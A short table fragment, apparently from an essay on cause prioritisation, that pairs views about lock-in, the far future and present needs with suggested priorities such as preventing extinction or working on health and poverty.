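| Lock-in lasts too | it may come within decades | Postponing irreversible decisions, improving those that people make, and working on other grand challenges |
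| Lock-in lasts too | it is probably 200 years or more away | Preventing extinction, doing research, and saving money for later |
| The far future matters | we can't tell which actions improve it | Work whose benefits we can foresee, over the next few centuries at most |
| Present needs come first | future people count for little or nothing in comparison | Health and poverty, and preventing disasters where this saves living people at a similar cost |
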